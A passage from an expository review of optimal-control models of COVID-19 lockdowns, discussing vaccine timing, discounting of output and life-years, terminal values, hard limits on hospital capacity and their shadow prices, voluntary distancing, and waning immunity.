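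Uncertainty about the vaccine date makes the policy less sensitive to the expected date. If the planner knows the date, moving it from day 580 to day 585 can make an entire strict lockdown no longer worthwhile. The same shift in the average of a random date only slightly changes the weight on each day. Holding infections down also keeps some of its value when the average wait is long, because the vaccine might come early.

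Schnyder and colleagues found this smoothing in simulations of people deciding how much to protect themselves. Behaviour changed more gradually with the expected vaccine date when that date was very uncertain, and approached the result for a known date as the uncertainty shrank. They report similar trends for a planner. Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt likewise found that the lockdown eased but did not collapse when they lengthened the average wait from 18 months to five years. Average activity in the early phase rose from 62% of normal to 80%.

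They also prove that when the cure has no fixed date, the best policy changes continuously with the share of people already infected. The paper claims the same for known dates, but that claim is false. With a cure due in 580 days, raising the share infected at the start from 0.0115% to 0.013% makes normal activity better than the strict lockdown in the calculation above.

A constant chance of a vaccine is convenient but unrealistic. Alvarez and colleagues assume that a vaccine and cure arrive together after an average wait of 18 months. This implies a 15% chance of having both within three months, which is very optimistic for a new virus. It also implies a 26% chance of having neither after two years. A distribution with a low chance in the first months and a later peak would be more plausible, but it would bring back some of the sensitivity to the date.

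### Discounting the days of an epidemic

In their objective, Alvarez and colleagues weight costs at time t by exp(−(r + ν)t), where r is the 5% discount rate and ν is the vaccine's arrival rate. An average wait of 18 months makes ν about 67% a year, or 93% of the combined rate.

| Time from the start | Weight with r alone | Weight with ν alone | Weight with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
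| 1 year | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 2 years | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 3 years | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Removing the 5% discount rate would change these weights as much as lengthening the average wait for a vaccine by five or six weeks. Nobody could forecast a vaccine's arrival that precisely, so it isn't worth debating whether r should be 3% or 5% when scheduling a lockdown.

The vaccine also makes permanent suppression affordable in a model with an infinite horizon. If suppression reduces output by 47% and future losses are discounted at 5% a year, it costs a total of 9.5 years of output when no vaccine ever comes. With an average wait of 18 months for a vaccine, the expected cost is about eight months of output.

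Some papers set the discount rate directly from the expected date of a vaccine. *COVID-19 pandemic control* (2020) tests daily rates of 1/500, 1/250 and 1/100, which correspond to average waits of 500, 250 and 100 days. The equivalent annual rates, 73% to 365%, are reasonable as forecasts of how soon the epidemic will end, but far too high as a measure of how much less future people matter.

Models differ in whether they discount later days. Cianfanelli, Maciejowski, Bognanni and their colleagues do not, and neither do Caulkins and colleagues in their 2020 paper. Discounting makes little difference over one or two years. Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt use a discount rate of 5% in their main calculations and zero in the theorem about a known date. Schnyder and colleagues include a discount rate in their equations but leave it out of their simulations.

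In the April 2020 version of the model by Alvarez and colleagues, the interest rate also sets the value of a life, so halving the rate to 2.5% would double that value from 20 to 40 years of output. Varying the rate without adjusting for this would mainly test the effect of valuing lives differently.

### Discounting years of life

The discount rate matters more when a modeller prices a death by the years the victim loses, because those years stretch over decades. Garriga, Manuelli and Sanghi (2020), in *Optimal Management of an Epidemic*, value the T years a victim had left as

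(1 − e^(−ρT)) / ρ

years, where ρ is the discount rate. The table applies this formula to someone who would have lived another 14 years. One column keeps the value of a year at $300,000. The last column starts from a VSL of $10 million for someone with 35 years left and works out the value of a year again at each rate.

| Discount rate | What 14 years count as | Price of the death at $300,000 a year | Price with the yearly value recalculated |
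|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.0 years | $4.2 million | $4.0 million |
| 3% | 11.4 years | $3.4 million | $5.3 million |
| 5% | 10.1 years | $3.0 million | $6.1 million |

With a fixed value per year, discounting at 5% lowers the price of this death by 28%. But if the value of a year comes from a VSL, discounting raises it by about half. The same $10 million is divided among fewer discounted years, so each one is worth more. An older person's remaining years also come sooner, so discounting reduces them less.

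Modellers can easily count every death for less than the VSL implies by calculating the value of a life-year without discounting and then applying it to discounted years. This mistake could change a lockdown recommendation far more than the choice of r for scheduling, especially near a price at which the policy jumps.

Discounting also narrows the gap between the years of life lost when a young person dies and when an old person dies. Someone who dies with 35 years left loses 3.5 times as many years as someone who dies with ten left, but only 2.1 times as many after discounting at 5% a year.

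Whether to discount life-years at all is partly an ethical question. People often prefer benefits sooner, which gives a planner who respects their choices some reason to discount. But a year of life at 70 is not obviously worth less than a year at 50 because it comes later. Modellers can discount the output lost to lockdown and leave life-years undiscounted, provided they state both choices and use a value per life-year consistent with them.

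### What happens after the last day

A planner with a fixed horizon has less reason to prevent infections as the end approaches. An infection on the last day has almost no time to cause deaths or further infections before the horizon, and the objective excludes any that come later. A day of lockdown still costs the same, so the planner lifts it early.

The long lockdown in the 2020 model of Caulkins and colleagues ends on day 291, about ten weeks before the vaccine arrives, and infections rebound modestly after it is lifted. The objective omits deaths after day 365, including those of people already ill on that day. Caulkins and colleagues defend this as a slight simplification because few people are infected by then.

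Ending the lockdown early is sensible if a vaccine protects everyone on day 365, because a small number of infections cannot grow very far in ten weeks. It would be dangerous if the vaccine were late or took months to distribute, because almost everyone would still be susceptible. Bognanni and colleagues assume that the United States can vaccinate 0.6% of its population a day. At that rate, vaccinating everyone would take more than five months. Their planner keeps some restrictions after the vaccine arrives and removes them gradually.

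The usual repair is a terminal value, which charges the planner for the state of the world at the end:

total cost = ∫₀ᵀ (cost on day t) dt + F(S(T), I(T))

The function F should contain the future cost of having S(T) people still susceptible and I(T) people infected. If a perfect vaccine arrives on day T, susceptible people add nothing to F, and Schnyder and colleagues include only the remaining illness of those already infected. If there is no vaccine, F has to include the epidemic that will follow. Including it in the one-year example at the start of this section would add about 201 days of output to the cost of suppression and make mitigation the better policy even at the short horizon.

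The objective also needs a terminal value for the economy, because jobs lost in a lockdown do not all return on the day the vaccine arrives. Caulkins and colleagues multiply the shortfall in output on day 365 by another 365 days, as if the economy recovered steadily over two years. Without this term, the long lockdown would have cost about 23 days of output less than the short one at the price where the two tie.

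Garriga and colleagues solve a second planning problem for the period after a vaccine arrives. In their model, the vaccine arrives at random after an average of 50 weeks, and the government can then vaccinate only about 5% of eligible people a week. In the baseline, the planner cares only about deaths beyond what hospitals could handle. Employment falls by 22% at first and is 35% below normal by the ninth week, before a gradual reopening.

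If the vaccine arrives in week 25, employment jumps from 71% of normal to 97%, although few people are immune yet. Infections then rise faster. The planner accepts this because vaccination will soon reduce the number of people who can catch the virus, so each infection today leads to fewer later. A vaccine that arrives in week 50 changes little because the planner has already lifted the restrictions.

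| Arrival of the vaccine | Deaths prevented, % of population | Output lost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Week 25 | 0.54 | $1.8 million |
| Week 50 | 0.18 | About $7.5 million |

If the vaccine arrives late, the cost per death prevented rises above $10 million. The planner follows the same policy until week 25 in every case, so a low cost may reflect an early vaccine more than a well-chosen lockdown.

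## Setting hard limits on infections, hospital beds and lockdowns

A modeller can also forbid an outcome, no matter what it takes to avoid it. Typical hard limits cap the number of hospital patients, the share of people in lockdown or the length of a lockdown.

A hard limit gives infinite weight to any breach and no weight to changes below the limit. Suppose a region has 100 intensive-care beds and the planner may not exceed them. The planner would close every workplace to avoid a 101st patient, but would not close one café to have 99 patients instead of 100. Nobody values patients this way, but the limit can be a reasonable shortcut if the harm rises steeply once the beds are full.

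### Filling the box

Miclo, Spiro and Weibull (2020), in *Optimal epidemic suppression under an ICU constraint*, solved the simplest version of this problem exactly. Their planner chooses the infection rate b(t), which is β without restrictions, and minimises

total cost = ∫ (β − b(t)) dt

while never letting the infected share I exceed a ceiling M. The model has no vaccine, and restrictions cost the same for each unit of transmission they prevent.

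The best policy has three phases. The planner does nothing until infections reach the ceiling. The planner then suddenly imposes a lockdown just strict enough to hold infections there, which requires b = γ/S, where γ is the recovery rate. As people become immune, S falls, so the planner can gradually ease the lockdown while infections stay at the ceiling. The last restrictions end when the population reaches herd immunity.

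Miclo and colleagues call this "filling the box" because a chart of occupied beds over time looks like a filled rectangle. Restrictions before the beds are full would only postpone the problem, at a cost. "Flattening the curve" with steady restrictions is wasteful by this measure because it leaves beds empty before and after the peak.

The formula for b in their main theorem contains an extra factor of the recovery rate, although the text gives the correct rule. With the values they use for their charts, the correct rule cuts transmission by 57% when the lockdown starts. The theorem's formula would cut it by only 28%, and infections would keep rising past the ceiling.

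### The price hidden in a limit

The shadow price of a limit is the cost saved by relaxing it by one unit. For this model it has a simple formula, which is not in the paper. Let D be the average length of an infection and P the peak that infections would reach without restrictions. At the ceiling, M/D of the population catches the virus each day, and the lockdown has to prevent a share 1 − 1/(R₀S) of transmission. Adding up these daily reductions gives

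least cost = (D/M) ∫ (1 − 1/(R₀S)) dS

where S runs from herd immunity up to its level when the lockdown began. In an uncontrolled epidemic, the same integral gives the further rise in infections from M to the peak, which is P − M. So

least cost = D × (P/M − 1)

shadow price = D × P/M²

Lockdown is measured in days of complete shutdown, and a day that halves transmission counts as half a day. Doubling the ceiling cuts its shadow price by three-quarters.

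The table uses an R₀ of 3 and infections that last ten days, which give an uncontrolled peak of 30%.

| Ceiling on share infected at once | Time at the ceiling | Cost in days of complete shutdown | Shadow price, in days per 0.1 percentage point | Share ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 652 days | 290 | 30 | 74% |
| 2% | 318 days | 140 | 7.5 | 77% |
| 5% | 118 days | 50 | 1.2 | 82% |
| 10% | 51 days | 20 | 0.3 | 86% |

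Miclo and colleagues draw their charts with a ceiling of 20%, but realistic ceilings are much lower, near the top of the table. The French values in *COVID-19 pandemic control* imply that intensive care fills up when about 1.3% of the population is infectious. At a ceiling of 1%, the lockdown lasts about 21 months, and adding enough beds to raise the ceiling to 1.1% would save 27 days of complete shutdown. A government that knew this would probably spend more on nurses and ventilators.

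### The deaths this objective ignores

The objective leaves out patients who die despite getting a bed, because Miclo and colleagues treat these deaths as outside the policymaker's control. If 1% of infected people die even with good care, a ceiling of 1% leads to about 500,000 uncounted deaths in a country of 67 million.

The planner can prevent some of these deaths, because the policy changes how many people catch the virus. With the values in the charts, 93% of the population is infected under the best policy and 96% without restrictions, although 70% is enough for herd immunity. The planner lifts the last restrictions at that threshold, when a fifth of the population is still infectious, and another 23% of the population then catches the virus. A few more weeks of lockdown would prevent many of these infections, and the planner would consider extending it if the objective gave deaths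 any reasonable weight.

Miclo and colleagues acknowledge that stricter suppression could be best if every infection did some harm and a vaccine was reasonably close. *Optimal shutdown strategies for COVID-19 with economic and mortality costs* (2021), a study of British Columbia, includes both conditions. Even with enough hospital beds, each infection has an expected cost of $33,600 for the risk of death and $1,574 for medical care. If the shutdown stays at one level until vaccination and a life is valued at $3 million or more, the best shutdown starts before hospitals fill and lets infections grow only slowly until vaccination brings them down.

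*COVID-19 pandemic control* keeps a limit on intensive care use and adds a penalty for deaths. Its planner starts with a strong lockdown, lets infections decline briefly, and then holds intensive care at capacity for about a year. Giving deaths more weight lowers the death toll and shortens the time at capacity. In the baseline, deaths fall from 9.8 to 1.7 per thousand people, about a sixfold reduction, not the nearly hundredfold reduction stated in the text. The immediate lockdown does not show that penalising deaths makes a planner act sooner, because the run starts with 0.5% of the population infected, about three days of uncontrolled growth away from filling intensive care. The quadratic lockdown cost also favours spreading restrictions over time.

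With a penalty in place of a hard limit, the planner may also choose to exceed hospital capacity. In *A Simple Model of the Production-health Trade-off During an Epidemic*, Andersson, Erlanson and colleagues (2022) penalize each patient beyond capacity. They prove that if the planner cares about both health and production, the number of patients will peak either at capacity or above it. In their example, the peak is above capacity when health and production have equal weight, and exactly at capacity when health has 95% of the weight. The peak is never below capacity because the model treats illness as harmless until hospitals are full and assumes that everyone eventually catches the virus.

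Whether a lockdown is worthwhile can depend on hospital capacity. *Reducing the basic reproduction number of COVID-19* (2022), which values deaths using quality-adjusted life years, finds that a British lockdown of any length costs more than it gains if hospitals have unlimited room. If room is limited, the average net benefit is positive for any lockdown ending between November 2020 and October 2021.

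### Whether a limit avoids valuing life

Some economists prefer a hard limit because it seems to spare politicians from putting a price on a death. Loertscher and Muir (2021), in *Road to recovery*, make this case for a limit set by hospital capacity. Once a government has decided that hospitals must not overflow, economists only have to find the cheapest policy that prevents this, which they can do without putting a value on life.

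American states were already using such limits. From December 2020, any region of California went into lockdown when less than 15% of its intensive-care capacity was free. New York projected hospital admissions three weeks ahead and planned to close non-essential businesses in a region if the projection exceeded 90% of capacity.

Pongou, Tchuente and Tondji (2022), in *Optimal interventions in networks during a pandemic*, use a stricter ordering. Their planner first keeps infections below a tolerable level and only then minimises economic losses. Economists call this objective lexicographic because it ranks outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. The virus spreads through a network of contacts, and the planner can choose a different probability of lockdown for each person. In simulations, people who are more central in the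 network are more likely to go into lockdown.

Pongou and colleagues also say that their approach avoids putting a precise monetary value on life. But when they estimate the tolerable level for 26 American states from nursing home data, they interpret it as the relative value each state puts on health and prosperity. States with higher estimated levels had more COVID-19 deaths in nursing homes and faster economic growth in 2020. If this interpretation is right, choosing a tolerable level involves deciding how to weigh health against prosperity. The estimates may also reflect things other than values, such as a state's luck or how well its residents followed the rules.

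The shadow price shows what a government commits itself to when it chooses a limit. Suppose that hospitals can cope with exactly 1% of the population infected, and that a day of complete shutdown loses a day of output. The second assumption is close to that of Caulkins and colleagues, whose lockdown cuts transmission by 68% and output by about 60%. Suppose also, based on their hospital figures, that a patient's risk of death is 1% when there are enough beds and 2.3% when there are not.

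Raising the ceiling from 1% to 1.01% would avoid three days of shutdown, saving 300,000 days of output per 100,000 people. But during the long stay at the ceiling, about 650 of them would fall ill when no bed was available, causing 8.5 extra deaths, and the slightly larger epidemic would cause another 0.3. The change would save about 34,000 days, or 93 years, of output for each extra death. Lowering the ceiling to 0.99% would add three days of shutdown and prevent only 0.3 deaths, which is about 2,400 years of lost output per death prevented.

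So a ceiling at hospital capacity is the best ceiling for anyone who values preventing a death at between 93 and 2,400 years of output. This partly supports Loertscher and Muir. Two ministers could disagree by a factor of ten about the value of a life and still choose this ceiling, because deaths rise sharply when the beds run out.

But adopting the limit still means favouring some values of a life over others. The usual American VSL, about 140 years of GDP per head, is inside the range. The 20 years that Alvarez and colleagues chose and British values based on QALYs are far below it, and a planner using either would let the hospitals overflow in this example. The calculation also compares only different ceilings in an epidemic without a vaccine, so it cannot show whether a government should fill its hospitals for 21 months or suppress the virus.

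Loertscher and Muir concede part of this in a footnote, which describes the limit as "a normative criterion that society has to choose". A society that finds the deaths at full capacity unacceptable could set the limit at 80% of capacity, or cap the peak number of daily deaths. It would still have to justify not choosing a lower number, as it would with a ceiling on total deaths.

*Welfare economics of managing an epidemic* defines the VSL as a shadow price. It is the welfare gained from having one more person alive, divided by the welfare gained from one more unit of income. A price and a limit are therefore two ways of stating the same trade-off, so a modeller who uses one can report the other.

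The limit also removes the planner's usual reason to lock down harder when a vaccine may be coming. Loertscher and Muir find that under a capacity limit, the prospect of a vaccine has almost no effect on the policy until it arrives. They present this as convenient because the government doesn't need a vaccine forecast, but it is also a serious defect. A vaccine arriving during the 21 months at the capacity limit could save many people who would otherwise die despite having a hospital bed, yet the planner has no reason to hold infections down for them.

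### Limits on the lockdown itself

Modellers often limit the policy as well as the epidemic. In the model by Alvarez and colleagues, when the planner stays at the 70% cap on lockdown for months, the cap determines how strict the lockdown is, rather than the price of a death. The cap's shadow price would measure how much the government would gain by improving compliance or finding more jobs that people can do from home.

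In Bliman and Duprez's problem, the objective has no penalty for lockdown, so caps on strictness and duration have to limit it instead. The planner starts lockdown at full strength near the peak.

They solved the problem for three lockdown durations, with a lockdown as strict as France's in spring 2020. The results show roughly how much each extra day of lockdown improves the best achievable outcome.

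| Maximum duration | Share ever infected | Reduction per extra day, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 93.3% | – |
| 30 days | 77.8% | 0.52 |
| 60 days | 69.8% | 0.27 |
| 90 days | 66.9% | 0.10 |

The herd immunity threshold is 65.5%, so extending the lockdown beyond 90 days reduces total infections very little. Bliman and Duprez also prove that a long lockdown can bring total infections close to that threshold only if it is strict enough. In France, it would have to prevent at least 44% of transmission, and the actual lockdown prevented about 77%. If a lockdown prevents less than 44%, infections pass the threshold while restrictions are still in force, however long the government keeps them.

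Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller (2021), in *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*, show that the best date to start a single intervention of fixed length and strictness depends on the planner's aim. In their main example, R₀ is 2.5 and the intervention prevents four in five transmissions for two infectious periods, or about three weeks if an infection lasts ten days.

To minimise total infections, the government should wait to intervene until close to the peak, when about 60% of people have caught the virus. Intervening then prevents most of the overshoot. To minimise the peak, it should start earlier, when current infections equal the peak of the later rebound. To delay infections for as long as possible, it should start at the first sign of the disease, although the epidemic that follows will be almost as large as if the government had done nothing.

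A single lockdown can at best halve an epidemic's peak, even if it stops all transmission and lasts until almost nobody is infectious. Suppose the infected share of the population would peak at P without a lockdown, and the lockdown starts when that share is I. Infections would otherwise have risen by a further P − I. When the lockdown ends, as many people are susceptible as when it began but almost nobody is infected, so the rebound peaks at P − I. The overall peak is the larger of I and P − I, which is smallest when both are half of P. The lockdown can therefore reduce a peak of 30% to 15%, which is still far too high if hospitals can cope with only 1%.

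Lockdowns prevent more infections when the start date can vary by place. Di Lauro and colleagues simulated populations of nine loosely connected communities. In one such population, the epidemic infected 75% of people without an intervention and 63% when each community locked down at its own best time. A single national start date reduced infections much less, because the epidemic had ended in some communities before it began in others.

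Limits on how long a lockdown can last need more justification than they usually get. Bliman and Duprez simply state that distancing cannot last long, while Di Lauro and colleagues note that the public may tolerate a much longer lockdown if the disease is more severe. A modeller who sets the maximum at 60 days for every fatality rate assumes that people would accept no longer a lockdown for a disease that kills one in ten than for one that kills one in a thousand.

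### Forbidding, penalising or limiting the risk

Hard limits can contradict each other. If a modeller caps infections at 1% and allows only one complete, temporary lockdown, no policy can meet both limits, and the solver will fail without showing which one to relax.

A steep penalty avoids this because it discourages the planner from breaking the limit without forbidding it. If the penalty is proportional to the excess, the planner keeps to the limit only when the penalty is higher than the shadow price. In the example with an R₀ of 3, a ceiling of 1% has a shadow price of 30 days of shutdown per 0.1 percentage point. If the penalty is only ten days per 0.1 point, the planner lets infections rise to 1.7%. *COVID-19 pandemic control* describes its intensive-care limit as a requirement but programs it as a penalty strong enough to enforce it in most scenarios. This is a sensible way to get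 an answer from a solver, provided the modeller checks whether the planner has broken the limit and reports the size of the penalty.

Neither method handles uncertainty by itself. A planner with perfect foresight can time a lockdown so that the beds just fill, but a real government that waited until they were full would be much too late, because people infected before the lockdown would keep arriving at hospitals. *Lockdown as a last resort option in case of COVID-19 epidemic rebound* (2021) calculates that, to keep the peak below 4,000 occupied intensive-care beds, France should lock down when daily admissions reach 3.0 to 3.7 per million people, or roughly 200 to 240 nationwide. This assumes that hospitalisations are doubling every eight to 20 days.

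A chance constraint deals with uncertainty directly by letting the planner exceed the limit with a small stated probability, such as 5%. Suppose there is a 5% chance that infections are at least 30% higher than planned. To keep the risk of exceeding the 1% limit to 5%, the planner must aim for 0.77%. By the formula above, this increases the time needed in complete shutdown from 290 to 381 days. Ministers can then decide whether the extra safety is worth three more months of shutdown.

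A chance constraint needs a realistic probability, which is difficult to estimate. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (2020) looks for policies for Austin, Texas, that limit the days in lockdown while keeping patients within hospital capacity. It projects that if the city permanently relaxed its lockdown in May 2020, 23,075 patients would go without critical care, with a 90% interval from 22,409 to 23,741. An interval of only 3% either way, months ahead, can hardly account for much uncertainty about how contagious the virus was or how people would behave. A chance constraint based on such intervals would give a false sense of safety. A chance constraint also treats an overflow of ten patients the same as one of 10,000, so it works better when combined with a penalty for each patient beyond capacity.

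Hard limits are best kept for things a government cannot do, such as sending home everyone who runs the power stations. Infections can exceed hospital capacity, and people die when they do. An objective that penalizes those deaths, and the deaths of patients who get a bed, describes the problem more accurately than a hard limit does.

If ministers still want a fixed limit, the modeller should show them its shadow price, which is how much the total cost would fall if the limit were loosened slightly. *The optimal spatially-dependent control measures to effectively and economically eliminate emerging infectious diseases* (2024) looks for the cheapest way to end the outbreak in the Chinese city of Xi'an within 46 days without exceeding hospital capacity. The paper chose that deadline because the city took 46 days, and it reasoned that the best policy should do no worse. But if taking 50 days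 would have saved a great deal of money, the city might reasonably have preferred that, and it would have needed the deadline's shadow price to know about the saving.

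## When the epidemic model, not the objective, decides the answer

Changing how the epidemic works in the model can reverse the recommendation, even if the price of a death, the time horizon and every limit stay the same. One change that matters a great deal is letting people protect themselves.

People stay at home when they hear that hospitals are filling up, but many planning models assume that people mix as usual until the government stops them.

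### What people do without a lockdown

Boppart, Harmenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Integrated epi-econ assessment*, credit Eichenbaum, Rebelo and Trabandt with the first model of an epidemic in a whole economy where people look ahead. In that model, working and shopping spread the virus, so people who fear infection do less of both.

People become more cautious as infections rise, which limits the epidemic. In *An Analytical Model of Covid-19 Lockdowns*, Rachel (2020) works out the result for a simple SIR model. Infections rise until going out no longer seems worth the risk. They then decline slowly, with each case infecting just under one other person on average, until the population is close to herd immunity. There is little overshoot, but the epidemic lasts about 200 weeks instead of 20.

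Under the formula that Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt use for private behaviour, with their values for the United States, people reduce their activity by 10% once 1% of the population has been infected, and by 24% once 3.5% has.

Because many people would stay at home anyway, a lockdown prevents fewer infections and costs less than a model without voluntary distancing would suggest. In *Internal and External Effects of Social Distancing in a Pandemic*, Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer (2021) put the cost of COVID-19 at $12,700 per American without any policy and $8,100 with the best one. That policy starts distancing immediately and keeps it up for a long time, but never pushes the effective reproduction number far below one.

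Even without a policy, their model reproduces much of the fall in social activity in American data. Private caution could therefore have caused the fall, but many Americans were under lockdown orders at the time, so the match doesn't show that it did.

In Boppart and colleagues' model, well-informed people who protect themselves reduce deaths by 80%, even if no cure ever arrives. The burden is very uneven, because it is mostly older people who stay at home. Output falls by only 1.5% in the first year, but the loss of wellbeing is equivalent to an 8.1% fall in consumption, because older people give up most of their social life. The planner spreads the restrictions more evenly. Output then falls by 9.7%, but the loss of wellbeing rises only to the equivalent of a 9.9% fall in consumption, and fewer people die.

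Private caution may also change whom a government should restrict. In *Optimal Age-based Policies for Pandemics*, Brotherhood, Kircher and colleagues (2025) recommend locking down the young more than the old, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from stricter rules for the oldest. A likely reason is that the old already protect themselves, although the models also differ in other ways.

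The epidemic model can also turn an extreme recommendation into a moderate one. In Chakrabarti, Krasikov and Lamba (2022), the best policy is a long lockdown of intermediate strictness. The government allows some economic output, and the lockdown and people's own distancing together hold the effective reproduction number at one.

### A lockdown that barely depends on the value of life

Rachel, an economist at the London School of Economics and the Bank of England, concluded that the best lockdown in his model barely depends on the value of a statistical life, so economists need not take a position on that value.

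The result comes from assuming that no vaccine will arrive. As with the infinite horizon described earlier, the population then has to reach herd immunity. With a constant fatality rate, this sets a minimum number of deaths, and the planner can only try to reach that minimum at low economic cost. Private caution doesn't explain the result, because Rachel's planner decides how active people are.

Locking down early does not help, because most people are still susceptible when it ends and a second wave follows. Locking down too late allows the overshoot. The planner instead waits until infections are high and then imposes the strictest lockdown available, timed so that infections run out just as the population reaches herd immunity. If S̄ is the herd immunity threshold and S̄_L is one divided by the reproduction number under lockdown, the lockdown starts when the susceptible share falls to

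S* = exp[ (1 − S̄ + S̄_L ln S̄) / (S̄_L − S̄) ]

This formula includes neither the price of a death nor the cost of a lockdown. With an R₀ of 2.5 and a lockdown that reduces it to 0.5, the planner waits to lock down until 54% of people have caught the virus and 23% are currently infected. On the French figures used earlier, 23% is nearly 18 times the level at which intensive care fills up.

The price does affect when the lockdown ends. Rachel considers the resulting health effects minuscule, but a rough calculation suggests they are small only when the price is high. The table keeps Rachel's lockdown start date and assumes that infections last nine days, 1% of infected people die and the lockdown reduces output by 60%.

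| Length of lockdown | Share ever infected | Output lost per extra death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | – |
| 18 days | 77% | 23 years |
| 36 days | 68% | 36 years |
| 54 days | 64% | 68 years |
| 72 days | 62% | 142 years |

At the usual American value of a statistical life, about 140 years of output per head, the planner keeps the lockdown for about ten weeks. At the 20 years that Alvarez and colleagues chose, a lockdown is barely worth starting, which fits their finding that a constant fatality rate removes the case for one. In a country the size of the United States, the difference between no lockdown and ten weeks is about 900,000 deaths. Rachel allows that a planner might avoid a lockdown if it cost nearly as much as the deaths, but here that happens at a value of life other economists have used.

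The model's assumptions matter even more. Rachel shows that a lockdown should start earlier and last longer when hospital capacity is limited, and that suppression is the best policy if a vaccine will arrive soon enough. He also warns against basing policy directly on the simple model. The value of a life can still matter when the model includes private caution. Boppart and colleagues include both private caution and a cure after 18 months, and their planner suppresses the virus if the value of a life is high but only protects the hospitals if it is lower.

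Rachel also argues that people can be too careful, which is the case for the inverse lockdown described earlier. *The macroeconomics of COVID-19 exit strategy* explains that people ignore how their activity brings herd immunity closer, and late in an epidemic this benefit can outweigh the risk they pose to others. A government that accepted this argument would have to persuade frightened people to go out, and be confident that no vaccine was coming.

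### How robust is a 38% cut?

The model of Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt leads to almost the opposite advice. Their planner immediately cuts American activity by 38%, starting in mid-March 2020, when about 0.01% of the population had been infected.

Both planners maximise people's lifetime wellbeing, and the main difference between the models is what a lockdown can achieve. In Rachel's model, no vaccine arrives, but a lockdown can prevent the overshoot. In Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt's model, 88% of people eventually catch the virus whatever the policy, unless a cure arrives first. A lockdown therefore cannot prevent the overshoot, and it saves lives mainly by delaying infections until there is a cure. Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt accept this simplification because it makes little difference in the first couple of years, when their results nearly match those of Farboodi and colleagues.

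They then changed the assumptions one at a time. The table shows the average cut in activity until 3.5% of the population has been infected or the lockdown ends, whichever comes first.

| Change to the baseline | Cut in activity | Share infected and still immune when lockdown ends |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 10% |
| Crowded hospitals make infections costlier | 38% | 14% |
| Treatment improves with experience | 34% | 8% |
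| Fatality rate 50% higher | 47% | 13% |
| Half of infected people know it, but others do not | 38% | 17% |
| New variants end immunity about once a year | 45% | 33% |
| People lose immunity after a year on average | 56% | 45% |
| Infections proportional to activity | 27% | 3% |
| People mind sharp falls in consumption more | 21% | 8% |
| Average wait for a cure of five years, not 18 months | 20% | 3% |

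Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt call the policy surprisingly robust, with three exceptions: re-infection, how people feel about uneven consumption, and the link between activity and infections. In the baseline model, infections are proportional to the square of activity, so a 10% cut in activity prevents 19% of infections. If infections are instead proportional to activity itself, the same cut prevents only 10%, and a lockdown is less worthwhile.

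The wait for a cure belongs on that list. A longer wait produces the mildest lockdown in the table, yet the paper describes the effect of changing it as small. The assumptions also affect the end of the lockdown far more than its initial strictness. Depending on them, the planner lifts the lockdown when anywhere from 3% to 45% of people are immune.

The tests also raise the price of an infection by at most half, through a higher fatality rate, whereas economists' prices for the same death can differ sevenfold. The table therefore reflects uncertainty about the epidemic more than uncertainty about the objective.

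About a third of the gain in wellbeing comes from the inverse lockdown that follows the restrictions. When infections are proportional to activity, that share rises to almost 90%.

### A thousandth of an infected person

Some recommendations depend on features of the equations that real epidemics don't have. In an SIR model, for example, a fraction of one infected person can restart the epidemic.

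Suppose that 1% of the British population, or 660,000 people, is infected and a lockdown reduces R₀ from 2.5 to 0.5. If infections last nine days, about a thousandth of an infected person remains in the model after a year of lockdown. When the government lifts the lockdown, infections grow from that thousandth back to 660,000 in about four months, so a temporary lockdown of any length appears futile.

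Rachel repeated his analysis with a more realistic rule, under which the virus is gone once fewer than one person is infected. The lockdown above then ends the epidemic after 34 weeks, and a weaker one that reduces R₀ to 0.75 ends it after 62. Tracing and isolating cases could replace the lockdown much earlier, once infections were down to perhaps 0.1% of the population. Rachel expects suppression to be the best policy for a wide range of values under this rule, provided tracing works and the virus does not return from abroad. With the same objective as before, the planner now tries to save most people from infection instead of letting 60% catch the virus.

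The number of people infected at the start can have a similar effect. Alvarez and colleagues start with 1% of the population infected. Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt criticise this share as unrealistically high and attribute it to the need to avoid numerical problems. Their own starting share is about 87 times lower, which amounts to about a month of uncontrolled spread if infections double every five days.

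A planner who starts a month late has fewer good options. Under the stricter British lockdown above, eliminating the virus would take about 23 weeks from the lower starting share and 34 weeks from 1%. A model that starts at 1% can still be useful for a country that is already a month late, but it is a poor guide to what a government should do when the first cases appear.

### When immunity fades

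The basic SIR model also assumes that nobody catches the disease twice. This favours mitigation, because the country has to go through the infections needed for herd immunity only once.

If immunity fades, the disease can keep circulating indefinitely. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 with waning immunity in the UK population* simulates Britain after its first lockdown. With the reproduction number held at one, the epidemic ends in May 2022 if immunity is permanent. If immunity fades, infections settle at 107 to 1,122 a day, depending on how quickly it fades. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and short-lived immunity, new cases could exceed 73,000 a day in January 2025, enough to overwhelm intensive care.

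Even the way immunity fades in a model can change how many infections it predicts. *Extending susceptible-infectious-recovered-susceptible epidemics to allow for gradual waning of immunity* compares three versions of a model with an R₀ of about 5, a seven-day infection and an average of one year's immunity. If people lose their immunity all at once, 1.6% of the population is infectious in the long run. If it declines gradually, 3% or 4.9% is infectious, depending on the shape of the decline. The lowest figure implies 0.8 infections per person per year and the highest 2.6, so a planner who assigns the same loss to every infection would calculate a total loss about three times as large with the highest figure as with the lowest.

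Fading immunity changes the long-run comparison between suppression and mitigation. In the model of Cianfanelli and colleagues, permanent suppression costs 173 days of output a year. If immunity lasts and no vaccine ever comes, no finite price of a death can justify that cost.

If immunity lasts a year on average and the other disease values stay the same, about 3.4% of the population would always be infected without restrictions, and 0.9% would die each year. Permanent suppression then costs less than living with the virus if a death is valued at more than about 51 years of output, which is well below the usual American VSL. This rough estimate assumes that later infections are as deadly as the first. If they were only a quarter as deadly, a death would have to be valued at more than 200 years of output.

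Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt found that fading immunity calls for a stricter lockdown at first, as the table above shows, but not for permanent restrictions. In the long run, the planner in their model chooses to keep activity at 88% of normal. People left to themselves would cut it to 62%, because fear would lead them to protect themselves from an infection they were likely to catch again anyway.

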